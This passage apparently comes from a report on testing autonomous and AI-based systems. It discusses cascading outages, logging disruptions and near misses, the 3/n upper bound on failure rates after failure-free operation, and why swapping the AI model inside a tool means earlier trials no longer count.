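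The outages show how far one failure can spread, but not that autonomous agents make failures more frequent. Woods's forecast is still a good reason to test the links between systems as well as the systems themselves. He recommends testing how well people and software coordinate when an event interrupts work in progress, and whether they can resume that work while the event's effects linger. Operators can collect some of this evidence from ordinary disruptions by logging when each party noticed the problem, what it did and when normal work resumed.

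Operation without failures, like testing without failures, can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If no failure occurs in 10,000 hours, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about three failures per 10,000 hours. Hancock and colleagues note that aviation accidents are so rare that a new safety programme has little room to reduce them and its effect is hard to detect. Operators therefore also need to record near misses, small deviations and leading indicators such as a loss of spare capacity. They should check periodically that these records still predict outcomes that matter.

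Evaluators also have to decide when old test results no longer apply. If a supplier replaces the AI model inside a mapping tool after 300 failure-free trials, the team is no longer using the version that was tested. The evaluator may have good reason to think the new version is similar, and can concentrate new tests on what has changed. But the 3/*n* bound for the new version can count only trials of that version, so *n* restarts at zero.
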